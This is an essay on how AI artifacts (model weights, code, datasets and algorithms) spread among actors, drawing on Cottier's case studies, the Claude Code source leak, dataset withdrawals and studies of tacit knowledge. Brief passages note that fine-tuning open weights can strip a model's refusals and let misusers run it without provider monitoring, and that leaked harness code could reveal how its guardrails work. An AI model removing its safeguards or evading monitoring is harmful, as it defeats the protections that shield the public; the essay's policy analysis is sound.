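# How AI models, code, datasets and algorithms spread among actors, and what this means for governance

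## What it means for an AI artifact to spread

AI diffusion is the spread of trained models, code, datasets and algorithms from the people who made them to others. In October 2026, for example, Meta put a trained model named Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face, a website where developers share such files, for anyone to download. According to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*, the model has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. Hardly anyone who owns two Mac Studios could have trained it, because training at that scale takes a data centre full of specialised chips and staff who can keep them working. But once they have downloaded the model, they can run it offline and alter it.

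Meta's licence requires a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. But the model file works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

Releases of this kind are now common. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model on 26 July 2026, the largest such release at that time according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The French company Mistral followed in late October with a one-trillion-parameter model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

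### Actors, artifacts and diffusion

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier provided terms for describing how AI spreads. The work consists of case studies of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, and eight similar models. An *artifact* is a product of AI research or development, such as a trained model, its training code, a dataset or an algorithm. An *actor* is any party that may hold or want an artifact. In the introduction, Cottier asks how advanced AI might spread "among companies, states, institutions, and even individuals". *Diffusion* happens when an actor acquires an artifact that another actor already has.

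The definition depends heavily on the word "acquires", which Cottier left vague on purpose. An actor only needs to obtain something that serves roughly the same function as the original artifact. A company can do this by downloading Muse Spark Open, or by training its own model to do the same job without copying Meta's. This is probably the right definition for governance, because a government worried about what a model can do gains little from securing one copy if several other actors have built equally capable models.

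Two models can score alike on programming and differ widely on chemistry, so the date on which a capability "diffused" depends on which function one compares and how close a match one requires. Every figure for the speed of diffusion implicitly depends on such choices.

Publishing a file online makes diffusion possible, but the file spreads only as actors take it up. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of downloadable models, lists 4 September 2026 as the release date of both GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the largest K2-Horizon model, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. In an early count, GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads and K2-Horizon had about 1,200. Downloads are a poor measure of how many actors have a model, since one organisation may download the same file many times, but a gap this wide suggests that free availability alone doesn't bring many users.

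Cottier calls artifacts "tangible", even though they are digital, to distinguish them from tacit or procedural knowledge, such as a researcher's sense that an idea is worth trying. A researcher can send a colleague a dataset in an afternoon but has no comparable way to send that intuition.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*, Toby Shevlane (2023) took up the similar question of how AI researchers might govern the sharing of their "software artefacts" in a field where open sharing is routine and expected. He looked mainly at the people who share artifacts, whereas Cottier looked at who obtains them and how.

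### How a language model comes to exist

Developers make a language model by applying an algorithm to a large body of data on many chips. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the process. The team works at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and its largest model has about 375 billion parameters.

Before training, those parameters hold no knowledge. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the team fed the model 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens in the team's training data were synthetic (generated or rewritten by software). The model's only task was to predict the next token. After each batch of about 34 million tokens, the training algorithm measured how wrong the predictions were and adjusted the parameters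 slightly to make the right tokens more likely next time. It made 450,000 such adjustments during pre-training.

Two shorter stages followed. In mid-training, the team used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increased the length of document the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. In post-training, they trained copies of the model in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. A checking program scored each attempt, and the algorithm reinforced what worked. The team then merged the five resulting sets of parameters into one in a few minutes.

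Such a merger is possible because training produces a very long list of numbers, called the *weights*. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights by exact count, which take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. The trained model consists of the weights and the code that runs them.

The usual measure of the work involved is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. (Chip makers quote FLOP *per second*, which is a speed. A training run has a total.) The standard estimate, which *Dion3* (2026) also uses, is

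training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens and N the number of active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing any one token. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23.6 billion of its parameters at a time, so its pre-training took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a floor for the whole project. It leaves out the later stages, the small experiments that came before, and the stretches of training that the team threw away after something went wrong.

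### Running a model, and holding one

Running a model takes much less computation than training it. The weights stay fixed, so the only work is making predictions, which takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The other 4 FLOP in the training formula are for calculating adjustments to the weights. A thousand-token answer from the largest K2-Horizon model therefore takes about 4.7 × 10¹³ FLOP. By this arithmetic, the model's pre-training used as many operations as some 45 billion such answers, which is why an actor that cannot train a model may still run one easily.

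Memory is often the tighter limit. The computer must have room for all the weights, including those that a given token skips. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each weight with fewer bits, at some loss of precision. OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it had stored most weights of its larger downloadable model at 4.25 bits each. That model has 117 billion parameters, but its file is about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Meta similarly compressed Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, according to SiliconANGLE. In Meta's own tests, the compression reduced performance little or not at all on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through a series of steps.

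Anyone may download a very large model like Kimi K3, but many fewer people can run it, even when it is compressed. At four bits each, its parameters would still take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any home computer has.

An *open-weight model* is a model whose weights anyone may download. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. Unlike most developers, the K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of training data along with their code.

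Most of the strongest models are not open-weight. Their developers keep the weights on their own computers and offer an *API*, an interface through which a customer sends in a query and gets back an answer. The customer can use the model without holding a copy, so the artifact itself does not spread. The provider can refuse a query, record it, change the model overnight or close the account. This control matters even for ordinary uses. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which had language models answer survey questions as simulated Koreans, compared a closed model with an open-weight one partly because a hosted model can drift between runs, while a user can keep a fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely. The study used both models through hosted services. Many people use open-weight models this way, but unlike customers of a closed model, they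 could take a copy if they wished.

### The four inputs

Cottier counts four inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. Some of these can spread as artifacts and some cannot.

**Data** can spread by copying, since a dataset is one or more files and a copy works as well as the original. A dataset's value depends on its size and quality. By quality, Cottier means how varied the examples are and how relevant they are to the abilities a developer wants.

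**Algorithmic insights** can also spread once someone has written them down in a paper or in code. Some are new procedures, such as the Transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all current language models are based. Others concern how best to use an existing procedure. For instance, the K2 Team tried many settings on small models to learn how much each training step should change the weights. They found that the best step size shrank roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters, so a model with four times as many needs steps about half as large. They used this rule to guide their choices for the largest model, where trial and error would have been too expensive. Because they published the rule, other developers can skip some of that search.

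**Compute** is not an artifact, because it cannot be copied like a file. The word can mean either the operations that a training run uses or the chips that perform them. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and each new training run has to perform its own operations.

**Talent** isn't an artifact either, because a developer can hire skilled people but can't copy them. It is the number of skilled people on a project multiplied by how skilled they are. The K2 Team's training log gives an example of their work. Late in the first phase of pre-training, the model's errors kept jumping at about the same place, and the run resumed from the same saved copy more than forty times. It got through only after restarting from a copy saved about 500 steps before that one. The team has chosen not to automate that decision, so when a run fails repeatedly at one point, an engineer judges how far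 to rewind.

A trained model is the product of four inputs (data, methods, chips and people), and it becomes a kind of input itself when somebody else builds on it. An actor can therefore get data, methods and finished models through diffusion, but has to find chips and people some other way. In Cottier's case studies, compute was the main obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise. Those findings date from 2022, when the models were far smaller and much less was available to download.

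### Other meanings of "diffusion"

Economists and sociologists mostly use "diffusion" to mean adoption. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) studied how new products and practices gain users over time. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the idea to great powers, and argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than from inventing it first. Adoption and the spread of artifacts can each happen without the other. A hospital that pays for an API has adopted AI without acquiring an artifact. If a spy service steals a file of model weights, an artifact has spread, but nothing in the economy has changed.

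*Proliferation* is the term for the spread of weapons, especially nuclear ones, and Shevlane's subtitle includes the phrase "AI proliferation". The word implies that the spread is harmful, which should be argued for rather than assumed in a definition. The physical comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. Chips are a better parallel to that material than model weights, which can be copied for almost nothing.

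A *diffusion model* is a method for generating images and video, and its name is unrelated to diffusion in the sense of spreading among actors. Developers add random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to remove the noise step by step. Given pure noise, the network can then produce a new picture. Diffusion models can also spread among actors. For example, the experiment in *Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware* (2026) began with the download of 41 gigabytes of weights for MiniMax H3, a video generator of this type, which then ran in compressed form on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory.

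The spread of artifacts matters for policy because it can affect who is able to build advanced AI and how long controls on access last. People who download Muse Spark Open can run and adapt it, but it is far from clear that the download brings them much closer to building its successor, which would still require chips and engineers. A developer can also restrict access by keeping a model's weights on its own servers. This works only until someone steals the weights, leaks them or builds something that does the same job, so its value depends heavily on whether that takes months or years.

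## Models, code, datasets and algorithms compared

How easily an AI artifact spreads and how useful it is to the recipient depend on what kind of artifact it is. Model weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, but a recipient with enough memory to run the model can use them the same day. A rule for training models more cheaply may fit in one line of a talk, but it is of little use to anyone who can't afford to train a model.

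### Weights

When a model's weights spread, what moves is a set of files holding the numbers, along with small configuration files that describe how they fit together. The time to copy them over a network is

seconds = 8 × N × b ÷ R

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes used for each, and R the speed of the line in bits per second. (The 8 converts bytes to bits.) GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes, and a line that carries one gigabit per second would transfer them in 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. Training takes far longer. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it published in 2022 to match GPT-3, its engineers kept a log that spans about eleven weeks. That is more than two thousand times as long as the download.

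The files have grown since then. The largest K2-Horizon model, at 758 gigabytes, would take an hour and 41 minutes to transfer on the same line. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about three hours at 4 bits per parameter and twelve and a half hours at 16 bits. An office with a good connection can therefore transfer one of the largest open-weight models of 2026 overnight and store it on a single hard disk.

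The new holder can run the model straight away on a computer with enough memory. In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that an actor could generate 150 million English words in a day with BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, by renting computing power for about $240. The same amount of text from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API cost about $4,000 at the time. He thought one very good computer science graduate who had taken a course in language processing could set up BLOOM to do this within three months. Free software for running downloaded models has since automated much of that work.

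A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing to adjust its weights by training it on a smaller set of new examples. This requires the current weights, the new examples and some code, but no record of how the weights reached their current values. The same procedure can teach a model legal vocabulary or train away its refusal to answer dangerous questions.

Fine-tuning can also give a model new abilities years after its release. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 405B in July 2024. In early 2025, other researchers released s1, a dataset of only 1,000 problems with long worked solutions, for teaching models to reason at length before answering. Anyone with the Llama weights could then add this ability at little cost. A developer who tests a model before release and finds it harmless has therefore tested only for abilities that people knew how to bring out at the time.

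Someone who has a model's weights cannot work out from the weights alone how the developer made them. As a much simpler example, suppose a scientist fits a straight line, y = ax + b, to fifty measurements and gives a colleague only the two numbers a and b. The colleague can predict y for any x, and can adjust the line if new measurements come in. But countless different sets of fifty points produce the same line, so no calculation can recover the original measurements from a and b.

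A language model has billions of numbers instead of two, and it keeps some traces of its training. It can sometimes repeat passages it has memorised, and the configuration files show how many layers and experts it has. But the finished weights do not record how the developer filtered its web pages or changed the step size during training, or which runs it abandoned. Outsiders know about the K2 Team's repeated restarts because the team published its log, and they could not have learned of them from the weights.

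A model's owner has almost no way to recall the weights once others have copies, as Meta learned when its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. The owner can ask websites to take the files down and can sue businesses that break the licence, but it cannot delete copies saved on other people's disks.

### Code

Three kinds of code matter here, each useful to different people. Training code splits training across many chips, calculates adjustments to the weights and saves copies along the way. Inference code loads finished weights and produces answers. The third kind, which developers call a harness, is software around the model that lets it open files, run commands and keep track of a long task. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a model plus a harness.

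Training code mainly saves time for actors who already have chips. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that the lack of public code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, by about two months, with a 90% range of one to six months. He estimates a delay of two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B, because Meta had more staff and experience and could write its own code more quickly. Nvidia published the training code for its Megatron language model but not the trained weights. This makes commercial sense for a chip maker, because the code helps customers train models on its chips.

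Inference code is the least secret of the three. A developer that publishes weights wants people to run them, so it usually also publishes the necessary code or makes sure common free tools support the model.

In the best-documented recent leak, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of a harness, its programming assistant Claude Code, on 31 March 2026. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reports that an update on npm, a public registry from which programmers download software, included a 59.8-megabyte internal debugging file that revealed about 512,000 lines of code. The file takes half a second to download at one gigabit per second. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a software company, posted a link at 4:23 a.m. New York time, and copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error. Boris Cherny, who created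 Claude Code, said staff had missed a manual step in the release process, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026).

Readers of the code could see how Anthropic had built a product with annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. They found unreleased features, including an agent called Kairos that runs all the time and takes on tasks unprompted. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers could study how the tool handles files on a user's computer and how its guardrails work. Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rebuild the core of the program in Python the same night and published the result as Claw Code. Researchers used the leak too. Barbaste and colleagues based their analysis of Claude Code on a circulating copy of the March source, though by July Anthropic's program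 had gone through many further versions.

None of these people obtained Claude itself. The leak included no weights, as IIPLA's *Anthropic suddenly cares intensely about intellectual property* points out, so anyone running a copy of the harness still had to pay Anthropic for access to its models or connect a different model. They also didn't learn how Anthropic trains its models, since the leaked code covers only the software around a finished model.

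How much a rival gained depends on how much of a coding agent's ability comes from the harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, an academic harness of roughly 100 lines, had a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. These results are self-reported and used different models, so they cannot show that the two harnesses are equally good, but they suggest that a strong model can achieve most of its potential score on this kind of test with a simple harness. However, Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a similarly bare harness. Adding tools and long-term memory raised its score, while changing the instructions given to the model did not help on its own. A good harness is therefore probably worth having, but competent engineers can build one without stealing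 it.

*Claude Code Leak*, by heise online, reports that Anthropic used copyright claims to have GitHub block about 8,100 copies of its code, then narrowed the claims to just under a hundred. The first round had blocked more projects than the company intended. Takedowns work less well against rewrites. A programmer who had translated the code into other languages wrote on GitHub that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Copyright protects a program's text but not the ideas in it, so a true rewrite may be legal, although it is less clear whether an overnight translation by an AI tool counts as one.

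Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code may also be weak. O'Reilly's *Who owns the code Claude wrote* notes that Anthropic's lead engineer says Claude wrote most of it, and that copyright may not protect machine-written code. If courts agree, companies that write software with AI will have less legal power to get even exact copies taken down.

Owners who release code under an open licence give up in advance the power to stop others using it. Google published Gemini CLI, its coding harness, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and the Chinese company Alibaba adapted it into Qwen Code, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) mentions. In May 2026 Google announced a closed-source successor. Alibaba can still use and change the version it already has, because Google's decision affects only the code it writes from now on.

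### Datasets

A dataset can be the largest of these artifacts. The K2 Team's 21.6 terabytes of training data would take two days to download at one gigabit per second. But a dataset can also be much smaller than the material it gives access to. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. Users download the list and then fetch the images from the websites that host them.

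Someone who obtains a dataset can inspect it, filter it and combine it with other data right away, but turning it into a language model also requires training code, chips and people who know how to run them. Cottier estimated for Rethink Priorities that producing the raw dataset for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, and that an average project to build such a model spent about 31 times as much on computation. Both figures are rough, and the ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 97. He also estimated that EleutherAI lost about four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to process one. A ready-made dataset was therefore a real help to a small group in 2022, but data made up only a small part of the total cost.

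Owners have tried to withdraw datasets more often than other artifacts, usually because the data included people who had not agreed to be in it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined what happens next, using three datasets that researchers had used to build systems for recognising faces and people. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a set of news photographs. MS-Celeb-1M is a set of about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people, which Microsoft collected from the web. DukeMTMC is camera footage of people on Duke University's campus. Microsoft and Duke withdrew their datasets in 2019 after criticism over privacy and consent.

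The three researchers examined how nearly 1,000 papers that cited the datasets had used them. They found that hundreds of papers published after two of the collections were withdrawn had still used them. Some of the experiments may have been finished before 2019. But the data also remained easy to get, because other people had uploaded copies and made derivative datasets by cleaning or relabelling the originals. A researcher could use a derivative without visiting the page where the owner had announced the withdrawal, and so might not know about it. Companies that trained products on the same pictures had no reason to report it, so the true extent of later use is probably larger than the count of published papers.

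A dataset's effects also spread through the models trained on it. If the owner of a dataset withdraws a million photographs, a face-recognition system already trained on them works as before. To undo this, the developer would have to retrain the system without the photographs, and the dataset's owner usually cannot force the developer to do so.

An owner can do somewhat better, as LAION did. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset down. It then checked the links against lists from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 of them, and published the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Users who still had the old version could compare it with the new one and delete the same links.

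A cleaned version of the dataset gives well-meaning users a reason to stop using the bad copy, which withdrawing the dataset without a replacement does not. Each holder still has to choose to switch. The image generators that others had trained on the first version, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, were already on many people's computers.

### Algorithms

An algorithm can spread as code, but often the important part is an idea that can be stated in a sentence. Scaling laws are a good example. They describe how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers at OpenAI published such laws for language models in 2020, and concluded that developers with more computation should use most of the increase to make the model bigger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that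 developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion, so the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

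One version of their result is the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is error that scaling can't remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With those values, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so most of GPT-3's avoidable error came from a shortage of data. The formula can also be used to find the model that reaches the same loss with the least computation. Since computation is proportional to N × D, one looks for the smallest product that keeps the sum of the last two terms at 0.31. The result is a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on about 1.2 trillion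 tokens. Its N × D is 1.8 × 10²², roughly a third of GPT-3's 5.3 × 10²².

This agrees with Cottier's estimate, in the Rethink Priorities study, that the 2022 revision cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent about threefold. The number depends on how one fits the formula. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024 and obtained different constants, which by the same arithmetic give a saving closer to 1.6-fold. Even the smaller reduction would save a lot of money on a training run that Cottier priced at $12 million.

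A sentence as short as "train a smaller model on more text" can give a developer the core of an algorithmic insight. It can pass in a conference talk, a job interview or a conversation between friends at rival companies. Nobody needs to send a file, so there is no transfer for a security team to notice or block. The listener can immediately plan a cheaper training run, but carrying it out takes data, chips and engineers. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* says that the scarce expertise lay more in overcoming the difficulties of training large models than in discovering new algorithmic ideas independently. This is consistent with ideas being easier to pick up from others than that expertise.

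Many useful methods take more than a sentence to pass on. For example, a developer needs a page of numbers to share a model's hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters for a model like GPT-3 saves someone else about 8% of the total computation needed to replicate it, with a range of 1% to 20%.

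An owner can't take back an idea once it has spread, and keeping it secret only works until someone else comes up with it. Cottier guessed that without the papers on GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, another actor would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. A six-month lead may still be useful to a company in a close race.

### Which kinds do most harm when published

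Cottier thought that the developers of powerful models should be more careful about publishing all of these. He ranked them from most to least potentially harmful: algorithmic insights, training data, trained models, software tools and training code. He was mainly concerned that publication would help more actors to build advanced AI and make it arrive sooner.

All nine projects that Cottier studied published details of their training process, model design and hyperparameters, which he considered the most harmful thing to release. But five withheld their training code, only one released its full dataset, and for the first two years nobody made the weights of a GPT-3-like model widely available. Firms plausibly shared their methods because scientists gain credit when others can check and build on their work, and because publishing good methods makes it easier to hire researchers.

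However, his own numbers do not fully support the order. He estimated that missing training code delayed the same EleutherAI project by two months and missing data delayed it by four weeks, yet he placed data second and training code last. He may have been thinking ahead, since he also suggested that owners prepare for a time when data becomes more valuable and easier to control. But as a description of what had slowed people down by 2022, the list seems to rank data too high.

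The ranking of trained models needs more revision. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. The open-weight models available then had arrived about two years after GPT-3, and companies such as Google already had better ones, so the released weights did little for the leading developers. Today anyone can download Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open, which changes the ranking in two ways.

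Misuse now matters more. Suppose a criminal group has a few good programmers but no prospect of training a large model. A scaling law would be useless to it, but it could start using a capable open-weight model the same day, without a provider monitoring it, and could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. For this kind of harm, the spread of weights matters most.

The other is that developers now use models to make other models. Much of the K2 Team's training data was synthetic, and a language model can write such text in any quantity. A developer with strong open weights can therefore generate some of the data it would otherwise have had to collect, which makes releasing a model harder to distinguish from releasing a dataset.

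When open-weight models are common, each new release also has less effect. If ten comparable models are already available, an eleventh helps a would-be misuser very little, though a model far better than all of them could help a great deal. Similarly, publishing an idea adds little if every leading developer has already found it. The harm from publishing any artifact therefore depends on how far it goes beyond what people can already get, so it can't be judged from a fixed ranking of artifact types.

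I would keep insights in first place for one purpose, which is predicting what helps the leading developers move faster.

Algorithms matter most to actors that already have chips, data and strong models of their own, because a better method is what they are most likely to lack. For everyone else, trained models now matter most, because code, datasets and algorithms all need a further training run or another company's model to do useful work.

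| Kind | What moves, and time at 1 gigabit per second | What the holder can do at once | What else the holder needs | Can the owner recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files of numbers: 350 GB for GPT-3, 47 minutes | Run and fine-tune the model | Enough memory and chips, inference code | No, beyond removing copies from public sites |
| Code | Text files: 59.8 MB for the Claude Code leak, half a second | Read it, change it, rewrite it | A model for a harness; data and chips for training code | Some exact copies, but hardly any rewrites |
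| Datasets | Text, images or links: 21.6 TB for K2-Horizon, two days | Inspect, filter and combine the data | Training code, chips, engineers | Only the official download; copies, derivatives and trained models remain |
| Algorithms | An idea, sometimes one sentence: no file needed | Plan a better or cheaper training run | Data, code, chips, engineers | No |

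## Tacit knowledge and what an artifact leaves out

A developer that has obtained code, data and a published method still needs people who can make them work together. Part of what those people know is *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how they use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot fully write down. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright, and children learn by trying it while an adult holds the saddle.

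Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that can be put into words or symbols, so it can travel in a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into that form. How easily tacit knowledge spreads depends on whether it could be written down. If an engineer has just never recorded how she rescued a failing training run, she could turn her know-how into an artifact in an afternoon, and anyone could copy it. If she can't describe what she does, a rival has to hire her, work beside her or repeat her years of practice.

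Harry Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do, like balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge is what people pick up only by taking part in a group, such as a sense of which results their field will find convincing. Training a language model takes little bodily skill, so the main question for AI is how much of the know-how is relational rather than collective. A company can lose any lead that depends on relational knowledge as soon as someone writes that knowledge down clearly and the notes get out.

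### Building a laser from a description

Decades earlier, Collins had studied how know-how spreads by following one device from laboratory to laboratory. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser produces a powerful beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas as a single arc, but the laser needs an even discharge. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called Origin, had one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

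Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that by the summer of 1971, seven British government and university laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already could.

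Collins mapped twelve transfers of useful information about building a laser, and in four of them someone had gone to work or study at another laboratory for a time. A British defence laboratory he called Grimbledon was the country's hub. The one Scottish department in the study learned from Americans instead, because its staff knew people there who had trained in the same research group. Help came only from people who had built a working laser themselves. Collins heard of two cases in which someone tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one, and failed.

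Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. One member of Origin told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for others to do it. Another scientist answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they thought to ask about.

Other gaps arose because the builders did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a circuit diagram that shows a large capacitor connected to the top electrode, but not where the capacitor should sit. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those with only the diagram naturally put the heavy component on the bench. The longer wire then had too much inductance (a tendency to resist rapid changes in current) for the laser to work.

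The shape of the electrodes caused the opposite problem. The laboratory that supplied the design passed on equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked. Collins thought that better cooperation between British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 on the electrodes.

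Collins concluded that every kind of knowledge rests partly on tacit rules which may be impossible to write down, but his examples support a weaker claim. The position of the capacitor and the looseness of the tolerances can each be stated in a sentence once someone realises that the reader needs to be told. By the time he published, a journal had printed instructions for one version with scale drawings and part numbers, although the American group he knew to be following them still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Most of what he observed was therefore relational knowledge. He also says that he chose a new, experimental field where such gaps would be unusually easy to see.

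Relational knowledge can still take a very long time to spread. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how Russian scientists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later and after some years of trying. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

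### Could nuclear weapons be forgotten?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the argument to a technology that governments had tried hard to contain. They claimed that designing a nuclear weapon depends on knowledge held by people, and that some of it would vanish if designers stopped work for long enough and trained no successors. Later designers would then have to reinvent part of the technology, even if they had all the documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the evidence at length in a chapter of MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*.

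The founders of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, thought that the physics was nearly settled and that the rest would be simple. According to The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the job would be too easy. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, reports that the first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff was around 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be routine.

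MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, so they relied on judgement gained by working with experienced colleagues and seeing predictions tested. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a motive to say this. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied that judgement played a role.

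The United States came close to losing know-how when it stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, a test of how weapons aged showed that the calculations had badly underestimated the effect of aging, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

Other countries' attempts to build an atomic bomb offer a rough test of how far a description can replace experience. MacKenzie gives these dates for the start of each programme and its first explosion.

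| Country | Start and first explosion | Much personal contact with an earlier successful team? | Began by copying an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955–1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955–1964 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it and spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British programme still took longer than the American one and eventually changed the design.

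These dates show that having a description did not make the work easy, but they are poor evidence that personal contact made it faster. Britain took five years with such contact and the Soviet Union took four without it, though Britain had less money and gave the project lower priority. As MacKenzie acknowledges, these periods also include the time each country needed to produce uranium or plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken.

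First tests are harder for the theory to explain. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could find out, every programme outside the United States succeeded at its first test. The first two tests by Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, failed, though it had chosen to try something new.

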